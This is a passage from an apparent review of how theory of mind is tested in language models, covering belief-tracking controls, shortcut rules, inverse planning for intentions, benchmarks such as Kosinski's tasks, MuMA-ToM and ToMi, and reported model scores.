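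Two further controls are less common. One replaces Ravi with a newcomer who has never seen the folder. Mei knows where it is, but the newcomer has no belief about it, so the correct answer is that we can't predict where he will look. Fabricius and colleagues found that children did not distinguish characters with a false belief from characters with no belief. A model that predicts the newcomer will look in the drawer also fails to make this distinction.

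The other control replaces Ravi's belief with a photograph, so the question is no longer about a mind. Someone photographs the folder in the drawer, Mei moves the folder, and the question is where it is in the photograph. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) used true and false photographs as a comparison for true and false beliefs. If a model fails on both the photograph and Ravi's belief, it probably has trouble with out-of-date information in general. If it passes both, it may be using the same method for each, and that method need not involve any idea of a mind.

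### How shortcuts score

A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers without tracking anyone's mental state. The table shows the percentage of questions that several shortcuts would answer correctly when there are two possible places. These percentages hold if the test includes reversed versions and balances the order of mention, and if being told about the move doesn't count as seeing it.

| Shortcut | False belief | True belief: he watches the move, leaves and returns | Average of these two | He watches the move and stays | No transfer | Informed |
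|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first place the object was in | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Name the place where the object is now | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always name the drawer, or the place the text mentions first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Assume that the character is wrong | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "He can't see it now, so he will be wrong" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
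| "He was away when it happened, so he will be wrong" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six get every false-belief story right, so a high score on false-belief stories alone is weak evidence. Adding an equal number of true-belief stories brings all but the last down to 50%. The last stays above 50% because it relies on whether the character was there, which is also what separates the two kinds of story. It fails only when the character was away but still has a true belief.

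One-sided tests have already produced misleading results. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Meta's LLaMA2 models outscored people at detecting faux pas, blunders a speaker makes out of ignorance. Follow-up stories that varied how likely the speaker was to know showed that this advantage was illusory. The models may simply have tended to say that people don't know things.

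Kouwenhoven and colleagues later reused Trott and colleagues' stories and found that larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. A test with only false-belief stories would have shown steady progress.

### "Did not see, so will be wrong"

The fifth shortcut in the table is a rule that Fabricius and colleagues attribute to many young children and call perceptual access reasoning. By the same rule, someone who does see a thing knows about it and so gets it right.

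On this account, as Hedger and Fabricius describe it, the child doesn't understand that knowledge lasts. Suppose Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to the green cupboard, goes out to play and comes back. The child treats his return as a new situation and reasons that Maxi can't see the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will go to the wrong cupboard. The correct answer is the green cupboard, because Maxi saw the chocolate go in. If Maxi had stayed in the kitchen, the child would have no new situation to judge and would answer correctly. A true-belief control therefore detects this reasoning only if the character leaves and returns after watching the move.

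The account predicts that children should get worse at true-belief stories as they get older, and then better again. Three-year-olds should pass because they simply name where the chocolate is. Four- and five-year-olds should fail because they use perceptual access reasoning, and older children should pass because they understand belief. In *True or False*, Boyer, Fabricius and colleagues (2010) found this pattern in a series of studies with 188 children.

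Giving each child one story of each kind shows which method the child is using. In one of these studies, 58% of five-and-a-half-year-olds passed both stories, 25% passed only the false-belief story (the pattern the rule predicts), 13% passed only the true-belief story, and 4% failed both.

Adding a third place, such as a shelf in Ravi's office, also exposes the rule, because it leaves two wrong places to choose from. Pesch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 36% of five-year-olds failed with two options and 65% failed with three. But a third option also gives children more to remember, and in Pesch and colleagues' own study of 85 children, working memory was related to performance on the three-option contents story. This is less of a concern for language models.

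Psychologists disagree about why children fail the true-belief story. Schidelko and Rakoczy think that four-year-olds understand belief but find the question strange. Everyone has watched the object move, so the answer is obvious. But adults don't usually ask what someone thinks unless that person might be mistaken, so the child suspects a trick question.

To test this, they gave 165 children aged four to seven various true-belief stories, some of which had two characters. In these, one character sees an object being moved, leaves and returns, while the other misses the move. Because the characters differ in what they saw, it makes sense to ask about both. A child who just names the object's actual location answers correctly only about the first character, and a child who uses perceptual access reasoning answers correctly only about the second. The children did well on both questions.

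Fabricius replied in 2026 that this result came from the older children, since four-and-a-half-year-olds scored 55%, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko answered in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that his figure includes children who had failed an ordinary false-belief story. Among children who had passed it, every age group was at least 75% correct. They are the right group to examine because the puzzle is why children who pass one kind of story fail the other. Rakoczy and Schidelko conceded that their analysis of this condition was exploratory, and they left open the possibility that children who understand belief sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

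The two-character story is useful for testing models regardless of who is right about children, because it makes the true-belief question less odd and fits two conditions into one text. However, it doesn't expose the last shortcut in the table, because a model that only checks who was away will answer both questions correctly. Using the no-transfer story or adding a third location does expose it.

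### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski combined most of these controls. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote stories for 20 unexpected contents tasks and 20 unexpected transfer tasks. Each task has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a reversed version of each. In the transfer tasks, the three controls are a story in which the character watches the move, one in which the character is informed of it, and one in which nothing is moved. A model solves a task only if it answers correctly in all eight scenarios.

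Each scenario has two prompts, one for the object's actual place or the bag's contents and one for the character's belief. That makes 16 prompts per task and 640 in all. The chance of solving a task by flipping a coin for each prompt is therefore

(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536,

and not the 1/256 that eight prompts would give.

Coin flips are a somewhat low baseline, however, because the prompts about actual places and contents are easy. A model that always got those right and guessed only about beliefs would solve a task with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Over 40 tasks, it would have about a 14% chance of solving at least one. Solving one task is therefore weak evidence, but solving eight by luck would be very unlikely.

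In 2023, two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, each solved eight tasks, or 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, with 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. The smaller and older models solved none. These figures are out of date. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task and found that average accuracy on the established kinds of question clustered between 90% and 100%.

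Scores fell as the test improved. Kosinski's first version, from February 2023, had only the false-belief stories and their reversals, and davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Reviewers and critics objected, including Tomer Ullman, who had altered two of the tasks so that the model failed. After Kosinski revised the stories, davinci-003 solved 60%. When he added the true-belief controls, it solved only 20%, so it failed at least one of those controls in two-thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75% over both changes.

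All-or-nothing scoring also gives lower scores than counting individual answers would. If mistakes were random, a model would need to get about 98% of prompts right to solve 75% of the tasks, and about 90% to solve 20%. They aren't random, and davinci-003's drop in score after the controls were added suggests that its mistakes were concentrated in the controls. This scoring complicates Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds because, as he says, studies of children usually score less strictly.

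Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the control stories were meant to exclude simple rules, but want further tests to address other explanations, such as learned associations. Kosinski answers this kind of objection by arguing that a model would have to produce a different pattern of answers for each small change to the story. That is a fair argument against a rule that ignores the changes, but it is less persuasive against associations that include them, such as one between seeing an object moved and knowing that it was moved.

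### Twelve stories in sixteen versions

Trott and colleagues wrote 12 transfer stories and varied each in four ways, with two options for each:

- The main character either watches the move or is away.
- The passage mentions either the original or the final place first.
- It mentions either the original or the final place last.
- The unfinished sentence at the end either states a belief ("Sean thinks the book is in the") or describes an action ("Sean goes to get the book from the").

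Every combination appears, so each of the 12 stories has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. Every passage mentions each place twice. In the true-belief passages, Sean watches Anna move the book, then goes to the kitchen and comes back. His absence interrupts his view in the way that exposes perceptual access reasoning.

GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) gave the correct place the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages. Any shortcut that averages 50% in the table would have scored 50% here, so the model was responding to whether Sean had seen the move. It was also responding to details that should not have mattered. It leaned towards the original place when the passage mentioned that place first and after "thinks", and towards the final place after "goes to get". The place mentioned last made no significant difference. Because every combination appears equally often, Trott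 and colleagues could measure each of these effects separately.

Kosinski tested what appears to be the same model, and it solved only 5% of his tasks. The stories and prompts differ, but much of the gap comes from the scoring. A model with a 74.5% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right less than 1% of the time. Scoring each passage separately shows which conditions a model gets wrong, while scoring a whole item shows whether it can handle all of them.

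The people in the study scored 82.7%, but the score depends on who is counted. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and showed each a single passage. They excluded 513 for failing to say where the object was at the start and at the end, and a few more for other reasons, which left 613. With nobody excluded, accuracy was 55.8%. Leaving out answers that named neither place raises this to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's score. Trott and colleagues think 82.7% better reflects attentive readers, since researchers usually expect adults to answer nearly all such questions correctly. GPT-3 passed both location checks on 86% of items.

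In all 192 passages, the object ends up in a new place, so a model could score 100% by checking whether the main character was away and, if so, naming the place where the object isn't. Detecting this shortcut would require passages in which Anna takes the book out of the box while Sean is away, reads a page and puts it back.

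## Testing the attribution of intentions

A tester can usually derive a character's belief from the story. If Ravi didn't see someone move the folder out of the drawer, he still thinks it is there, and any other answer is wrong. Intentions don't follow from a story in this way, because one action can serve several purposes. If Mei takes Ravi's keys off his desk and puts them in a drawer, she may be tidying up or hiding them from him. Both explanations fit her action, so a test-taker can only judge which is more probable.

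According to *CoMMET* (2026), a test based on psychologists' story booklets, most tests for language models still concentrate on belief. One reason may be that it is hard to defend a single right answer about intentions.

### Inverse planning

A person who is planning starts from a goal and works out which action would achieve it. An observer who wants to explain an action has to work backwards to the goal. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning and express it with Bayes' rule:

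P(goal | action, belief) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior probability, or how likely the goal seemed before the action. The term before it is the probability that someone with that goal and that belief would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms for each possible goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to 1.

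Suppose an observer familiar with the office assigns a prior probability of 0.7 to tidying and 0.3 to hiding. Mei then waits for Ravi to leave before moving the keys. Someone who is tidying has little reason to wait, so the observer assigns waiting a probability of 0.2 if she is tidying and 0.9 if she is hiding the keys.

- Tidying: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- Hiding: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- P(hiding | she waited) = 0.27 / (0.14 + 0.27) ≈ 0.66

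The wait has more than doubled the probability that Mei is hiding the keys, but there is still about a one in three chance that she is tidying. A more trusting observer, who began with a probability of 0.1 that she was hiding them, would end at 0.33. The two observers would disagree about Mei's intention even though they agree about what happened and about how tidy and spiteful people behave.

Further evidence can bring the two observers' estimates closer together. Suppose Ravi comes back and asks where his keys are, and Mei says she has no idea. If someone hiding the keys would give that reply with probability 0.8, and someone who was tidying would give it with probability 0.05, the first observer's estimate that Mei was hiding them rises from 0.66 to 0.97, and the second's rises from 0.33 to 0.89.

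Researchers who build such models don't usually guess the probability of each action by hand. They assume that people tend to choose efficient means to their goals. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, use the formula

P(a | b, g) = exp(−β Q(a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(a′)).

Here Q(a) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g by starting with action a, given the actor's beliefs about the world, and the sum runs over all available actions. The larger β is, the more reliably the actor chooses the action with the lowest Q(a). If β is 0, every action is equally likely.

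In one test, 100 people watched a player walk through a maze to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and some keys were in closed boxes whose contents the player knew but the onlookers didn't. The onlookers inferred both the player's goal and the player's beliefs from the same movements. When the player picked up a red key, they concluded that the goal was the one gem that required it. When the player still needed a blue key but walked past a box, they concluded that the player believed there was no blue key in it. The model's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a simpler rule, that players always move closer to what they want, the correlation for goals was only 0.17.

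### When acting unseen is evidence

The formula uses the actor's belief, so Mei's timing is evidence about her motive only if she knew that Ravi had left. In each row of the table, Ravi has in fact left the room and Mei puts his keys in the drawer.

| What Mei believes as she moves the keys | Probability of her action if tidying | Probability of her action if hiding | Resulting probability that she is hiding them |
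|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi has left, as she was waiting for him to do | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| She hasn't noticed whether he is there | Same as for hiding | Same as for tidying | 0.30 |
| Ravi is still sitting behind her | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

In the last row, Mei thinks she is moving the keys in full view. She would do this 80% of the time if she were tidying and 10% of the time if she were hiding them. In the middle row, Ravi's absence is a coincidence, so the observer's estimate stays at the prior. That row assumes that someone hiding keys is no more likely than someone tidying to check who is there. In reality, not checking is slight evidence that Mei was tidying.

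If Ravi watches through a window and Mei doesn't know it, the answer is still 0.66, even though he saw her. A test-taker must therefore use the belief update rule to work out what Mei thinks Ravi can see before weighing her motive. A model that gets the motive wrong may have made its mistake in that earlier step.

The order of the three rows is much easier to defend as a reference answer than 0.66, which is calculated from guesses. A tester can write all three versions and check whether the model rates hiding as most likely in the first and least likely in the last.

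In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested a similar dependence on what the actor could see. They told GPT-4o about someone who starts near an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walker probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, the same route suggests no firm preference.

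GPT-4o had to divide probability among 20 possible explanations. When the restaurant was closed and the model answered directly, it gave the correct explanation 1.2%, less than the 5% that an even split would give. Gelpí and colleagues then had it estimate how likely each step was under each explanation, and combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. This raised the probability of that explanation to 48.4% when the restaurant was closed, compared with 0.3% when it was open. GPT-4o is no longer current, but the result suggests that its direct answers left out much of what it could work out about how people with given tastes behave.

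### Asking why someone said something

Most psychological tests of intention are short stories followed by a question about a character's motive or knowledge. The table gives one item for each main form.

| Form | Item | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lie | Ravi's aunt has knitted him a jumper that he finds ugly, and he tells her it is lovely | Why did he say that? | To spare her feelings |
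| Sarcasm | A boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour falls and bursts, and his father comes in and remarks on how clean everything is | Why did he say that? | He means the opposite |
| Double bluff | A clever player in hide-and-seek thinks the shed is the obvious hiding place and hides there anyway | Why there? | The seeker will rule out such an obvious place |
| Hint | A friend beside a closed window says that it's a bit hot | What does she want? | Someone to open the window |
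| Faux pas | Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, and Jill has only just bought them | Did Lisa know they were new? | No |
| Accidental or deliberate harm | Mei shreds Ravi's only copy of a contract, thinking it is a spare | Did she mean to destroy his only copy? | No |
| Helping or hindering | Kevin wants a magazine, and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that she knows has none in it | Is she helping or hindering him? | Hindering |

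The white lie and the contract are made-up examples. The sarcasm and double bluff items come from de Haan and colleagues, the hint and faux pas from *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and the last item from *MuMA-ToM*, by Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024).

The first three forms belong to the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues used a version with seven types of story, which also include ordinary lies, pretend play, jokes and misunderstandings. They first asked each model whether what the character said was true, then why the character said it. An answer earned two points if both the result and the reasoning were right, one if it came close, and none otherwise. The scores below are fractions of the maximum.

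| Model | The five other types | Sarcasm | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, writing out its reasoning | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude, answering directly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3-mini | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

A model would score 0.83 if it lost a single point on one of three answers, so the differences between these models are tiny. The explanations that lost points also made some sense. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm in the flour story but decided that the father had seen only the clean part of the kitchen. In the hide-and-seek story, the player wants to avoid being found immediately, and the shed offers better cover than the alternative, a tree. Some models considered a double bluff but concluded that the player chose the shed for its cover.

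De Haan and colleagues suggest that models miss the sarcasm because they can't picture a kitchen covered in flour. That is plausible for the flour story but less so for the shed story, which fits both explanations as they describe it. A test writer could make only the double bluff fit by making the two hiding places equally good and having the player think about what the seeker expects.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

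James Strachan and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of models and people on these tests in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave each test to about 50 people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, using 15 separate chats per model. GPT-4 scored higher than people on hints, irony and the Strange Stories. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and the Strange Stories but did worse on irony, and LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on all three. The researchers also wrote new items for the tests that were already public. GPT-4 did no worse on the new items, so it had not simply memorised the published stories.

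The exception was the faux pas test, on which GPT-4 scored well below people. In a story where Lisa criticises Jill's new curtains, it recognised that Jill would feel hurt. But it erred when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, usually replying that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models said that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might have identified both possibilities but been unable to rank them. Or it might have ranked them correctly but avoided committing to an answer. To test these explanations, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation.

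But "she didn't know" was the right answer to every item in the faux pas test, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also have scored 100%. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another that the speaker did, and a neutral version gave no indication. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction between versions, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B, whose high faux pas score had turned out to be illusory, gave much the same answers to the neutral version and the version implying knowledge. It also reported for every story that somebody had said something they shouldn't have, even when nobody had.

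These results are good evidence that GPT-4 could rank the two possibilities. Strachan and colleagues attribute its caution to training meant to stop models from making things up, but they didn't test this explanation.

GPT-4's original answer was also defensible. The story doesn't say that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. Readers infer it because a best friend would be much less likely to call them horrible if she knew than if she didn't. This is inverse planning with knowledge as the unknown, and it gives a probability. But "Did Lisa know?" has to be answered yes or no, so a test-taker who wants certainty first will fail. In the neutral stories, where neither answer was clearly better, GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 responses and people in 28 of 303. People seem more willing to pick an answer when the evidence is inconclusive, and a test scored by their answers counts that willingness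 as success.

### Harm, help and mistaken beliefs

Tests of accidental and deliberate harm keep the action the same and change what the actor believes. In the contract story, the writer can independently vary whether the paper is Ravi's only copy and whether Mei thinks it is. The system is then asked whether Mei meant to destroy his only copy.

| | Mei thinks it is a spare | Mei thinks it is the only copy |
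|---|---|---|
| It is the only copy | No (an accident) | Yes (deliberate harm) |
| It is a spare | No (nothing went wrong) | Yes (a failed attempt) |

A model that judges by the damage gets only two of the four cases right. The cases in the right-hand column also need to state a motive. Without one, Mei might have knowingly shredded the only copy because a manager told her that Ravi no longer needed it, in which case she meant to destroy it but not to harm him.

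Helping and hindering are harder to tell apart, because they depend on what one person thinks another wants. If Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it, she may be misleading him, or she may be trying to help but wrongly believe it is there. Shi and colleagues designed MuMA-ToM to test this distinction. It has 900 three-option questions about 225 computer-generated household scenes, each involving two people and presented partly in video and partly in text.

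When one person may be helping or hindering another, a scene has three unknowns: what the first person believes about the object, whether they are trying to help or hinder, and what they think the second person wants. Several combinations usually fit the same events, so most questions specify two of the unknowns and ask about the third. For example, John asks where the beer is, Mary suggests the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have helped him on purpose, or she may have tried to mislead him and been wrong about where the beer was. The question specifies that she was trying to hinder him and asks where she is *least* likely to have thought the beer was, which is the coffee table.

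When a question is about what one person thinks another wants, each option combines that belief with a motive, which can make the question too easy. In one example, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The options are that Sarah thought he wanted it on the desk and moved it to help him, thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it to hinder him, or thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it to help him. The first two make no sense, so a reader can pick the third without watching the video. The question still tests whether a model understands what helping is, but not whether it can infer a motive from behaviour.

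The models of 2024 did badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest among those that Shi and colleagues asked directly, with 56.4%, against 93.5% for people. Most models did well when the question assumed that someone was helping and poorly when it assumed hindering. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even with a correct list of everyone's actions, so misperceiving the actions was not the main reason. Models were better at producing a lie for a character who wanted to mislead someone than at recognising one. Shi and colleagues used this strength in a method that estimates how likely each action and remark would be under each combination of belief and motive, as in inverse planning. The method scored 76.6%.

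### Inferring what someone is looking for

MMToM-QA, which Jin and colleagues published in 2024, is about one person searching a home for an object. It has 134 videos with text descriptions and 600 questions with two options each, half about what the person believes and half about what they are looking for. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports that GPT-4V, an early model that could take images, recognised true beliefs well but failed on false beliefs and goals.

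*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on both tests. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test-taker | MuMA-ToM: belief | MuMA-ToM: help or hinder | MuMA-ToM: belief about another's goal | MMToM-QA: belief | MMToM-QA: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 33 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 88.5 |
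| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 91.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored almost as well as people on MuMA-ToM's question about another person's goal and slightly better than people on MMToM-QA's belief questions, but it did no better than chance on MMToM-QA's goal questions. A model can therefore track what someone believes almost perfectly and still fail to work out what that person wants, which is a good reason to report the two scores separately.

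Reasoning models also had trouble with the goal questions. De Haan and colleagues reprint results for a text-only version, in which OpenAI's o1 at its best setting scored 60.2% on goals and 94.1% on beliefs, and DeepSeek R1 scored 24.5% and 73.5%. R1's 24.5% is far below chance, so it must have systematically favored the wrong option. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, answered only 1.3% of one kind of goal question correctly.

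A person's search may mislead a model that connects people with the objects they have just been near. Someone who opens a cupboard, looks inside and takes nothing probably doesn't want anything in it, but such a model would choose one of the objects inside as the one the person wants.

PIP-ToM, the method in the last row, keeps a separate record of what each person saw, did and heard, and uses it to adjust the scores in an inverse-planning calculation. With PIP-ToM, GPT-5.4's score on goals rose from 49.7% to 91.3%, so the scenes contain enough information to answer. However, Liao and colleagues adapted the method to the types of question in these tests, and its scores are not evidence of how GPT-5.4 would perform unaided in a new setting.

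Both tests cover a narrow range of behaviour. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the household settings and synthetic videos as the main limitation of such tests. MuMA-ToM also includes only three motives (helping, hindering and acting independently), which leaves out others such as wanting to impress, tease or get even.

### Using people's judgments as the standard

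Some tests deliberately leave several goals plausible and ask for the probability of each. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, say that such questions have no true answer to score against. They asked people to rate how likely each goal was and scored models by how closely the models' ratings correlated with people's.

Researchers changed the rules of the maze with the gems. In one maze, the player walks past some nearby blue keys towards a more distant one. If each key opens only one door, people think gem B is the most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have taken the closer keys. If a key can open any number of doors, the distant key is also enough to reach gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. The language models that answered directly, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, generally chose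 B alone.

Across all the mazes with reusable keys, o3's ratings correlated with people's at 0.52, compared with 0.73 under the ordinary rule. A program that used a smaller language model to write down the rules and then calculated the probabilities by inverse planning scored 0.75 with reusable keys and 0.79 under the ordinary rule. The ratings of one half of the people correlated with those of the other half at 0.80 and 0.78 respectively, so the program's scores were close to the best that could be expected.

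This scoring method rewards a model for being unsure when people are unsure, which a multiple-choice question can't do. It also rewards sharing people's errors. If most people are too quick to suspect Mei of hiding the keys, a model that judges her more fairly will score lower.

### Hidden roles and opponents' moves

In a game, the tester can assign each player a hidden aim and check the answer against it. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, used a game to test what they call attributional inference, which means choosing the intention that best explains what someone has said or done, then drawing a conclusion from it. Suppose the head of a company that is up for sale cancels the signing and talks to another bidder. The most likely intention is to start a bidding war, and a buyer might conclude that it should make a slightly better offer with a deadline.

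In their game, Undercover-V, five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a similar one, such as "apple". At first, none of the players, including the spy, knows who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence, without lying, and then all six vote to eliminate someone. The spy wins by surviving until only two players remain.

Quan and colleagues compared three kinds of player, all based on older models such as GPT-4o and Mixtral. The first responded to the descriptions without considering who was the spy, the second first inferred everyone's role, and the third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments. As spies, they won 9.58%, 13.75% and 17.08% of their games. Each kind played 240 games as the spy, 30 for each of four models against each of two kinds of opponent, so they won 23, 33 and 41 games.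 Chance could easily produce the difference of ten wins between the first two. The comparison also favours the players with the theorem prover, because they never faced opponents that had one, while the other two kinds did.

The game may also have little to do with intentions. A player can find the spy by noticing that one description fits an apple better than a banana, without considering what anyone wants. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduces intention to a choice between two roles tied to a pair of words. Because it bans lying, it also leaves out the deception that makes hidden aims hard to detect in ordinary life.

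Repeated games let the tester check a model's predictions against the opponent's next move. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a program played an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game and did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

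Three other models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, earned more in the inspection game when the prompt made them predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, but DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so accurate predictions can't explain why DeepSeek and Gemini earned more.

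## Generating scenarios by program

Kosinski needed a research assistant to write 40 tasks, whereas a program can produce as many stories as the tester wants. That allows the tester to measure each type of story and question separately, or to train a model on one batch and test it on another. A model released before a batch was generated can't have trained on it, although the plots may still be familiar. The program also calculates each reference answer from its own record of events, so nobody has to judge what each character believes.

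The drawback is that programs build stories in regular ways, so a model can learn a regularity instead of tracking beliefs. Test makers have removed one regularity after another.

### The parts of a generator

A generator keeps a world state, which records where every character and object is, and a record of each character's beliefs. It also has a list of actions, such as entering a room, leaving it, moving an object or telling someone something. Each action has a precondition (Ravi can't leave the office unless he is in it). It also has instructions for changing the world state, and for changing the belief records according to the belief update rule. The program repeatedly chooses a permitted action and updates the world state and belief records. It then turns the list of chosen actions into prose and reads the answers off the records.

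ExploreToM, a generator that Sclar, Yu and colleagues describe in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024), defines leaving a room roughly as follows. Let w(x) be where x is, b₁(p, x) where p believes x is, and b₂(p, q, x) where p believes that q believes x is. If Ravi leaves the office, and W is the set of people who were in it, including him, the new values are:

- w(Ravi) = not in the office
- b₁(p, Ravi) = not in the office, for every p in W
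- b₂(p, q, Ravi) = not in the office, for every p and q in W

Everything else stays the same. If Mei is in the office and Tom is in the kitchen, Mei knows that Ravi has left, Tom thinks Ravi is still there, and Mei thinks that Tom thinks so.

### ToM-bAbI and ToMi

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) uses a small grammar to generate three types of story. The set is usually called ToM-bAbI, after bAbI, an earlier collection of simple reasoning exercises. The containers in the stories are transparent, so anyone who enters a room sees where the object is.

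| Story type | Events after Anne and Sally enter and the milk is in the fridge | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Anne moves the milk to the pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| False belief | Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk | Fridge | Fridge |
| Second-order false belief | Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves, Sally returns | Pantry | Fridge |

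The events in each type always come in the same order. In the published examples, the three types have four, five and seven sentences, so a model could answer every question by counting sentences and learning this table. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four small neural networks on the stories, and the best version of each scored 100% when it saw one story at a time. When they inserted irrelevant sentences at random points in the test stories, scores fell to between 88% and 96%, although such sentences shouldn't affect a model that follows the events.

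One network usually did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, the reverse of what psychologists find in people. This may be because, as the table shows, the second-order answer is the fridge in both kinds of false-belief story, while the first-order answer differs between them. To test this, Nematzadeh and colleagues gave both kinds the same first-order answer, even though this made some of the answers wrong. The network's typical accuracy rose to nearly 100%. It had been learning which answers went with which stories, whether or not the answers made sense.

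Le, Boureau and Nickel created ToMi to break up this regularity, and they describe its generator in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019). The generator randomly varies who enters first, who moves the object, and whether departures come before or after the move. A third character may enter and leave, and sentences about what people like or dislike appear at random points. Since the order of events no longer determines a story's type, the program identifies the type by tracking the characters' beliefs. It then discards surplus stories so that all three types are equally common.

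But the object still moves exactly once in every ToMi story, which allows the same shortcut as Trott and colleagues' passages. For any character who missed the move and didn't come back, a model can name the place where the object isn't. ToMi also chooses objects and containers independently, which produces some odd pairings. Its stories are vague about where the containers are, which caused the disputed apple-and-pantry answers described earlier.

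### Nesting beliefs more deeply

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to fourth-order questions, such as where Aiden thinks Emma thinks Isabella thinks Charlotte thinks the pear is. Five characters enter a room and leave one at a time, and some of them move the object before they go. A story has one to three such rounds and, on average, more than seven containers, so a model can no longer succeed by choosing between two places.

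In half the stories, characters also lie about where the object is. He and colleagues attach rules to every story that determine whether a listener believes the lie. For example, characters tend to lie, but a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. The reference answers are correct only under these rules, and people who expected everyone to lie would hardly trust someone for leaving later.

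GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions correctly when it gave only an answer and 60% when it explained its reasoning. He et al. also report joint accuracy, which credits an answer only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. Joint accuracy fell from nearly 100% for questions about the object's actual location to nearly zero for fourth-order beliefs. Some of that fall is built into the measure, as with Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring, but GPT-4's ordinary accuracy fell too. It also seems to have skipped most of the nesting in fourth-order questions, since its answers to them matched its first-order answers 60% of the time, while the correct answers matched only 22% of the time.

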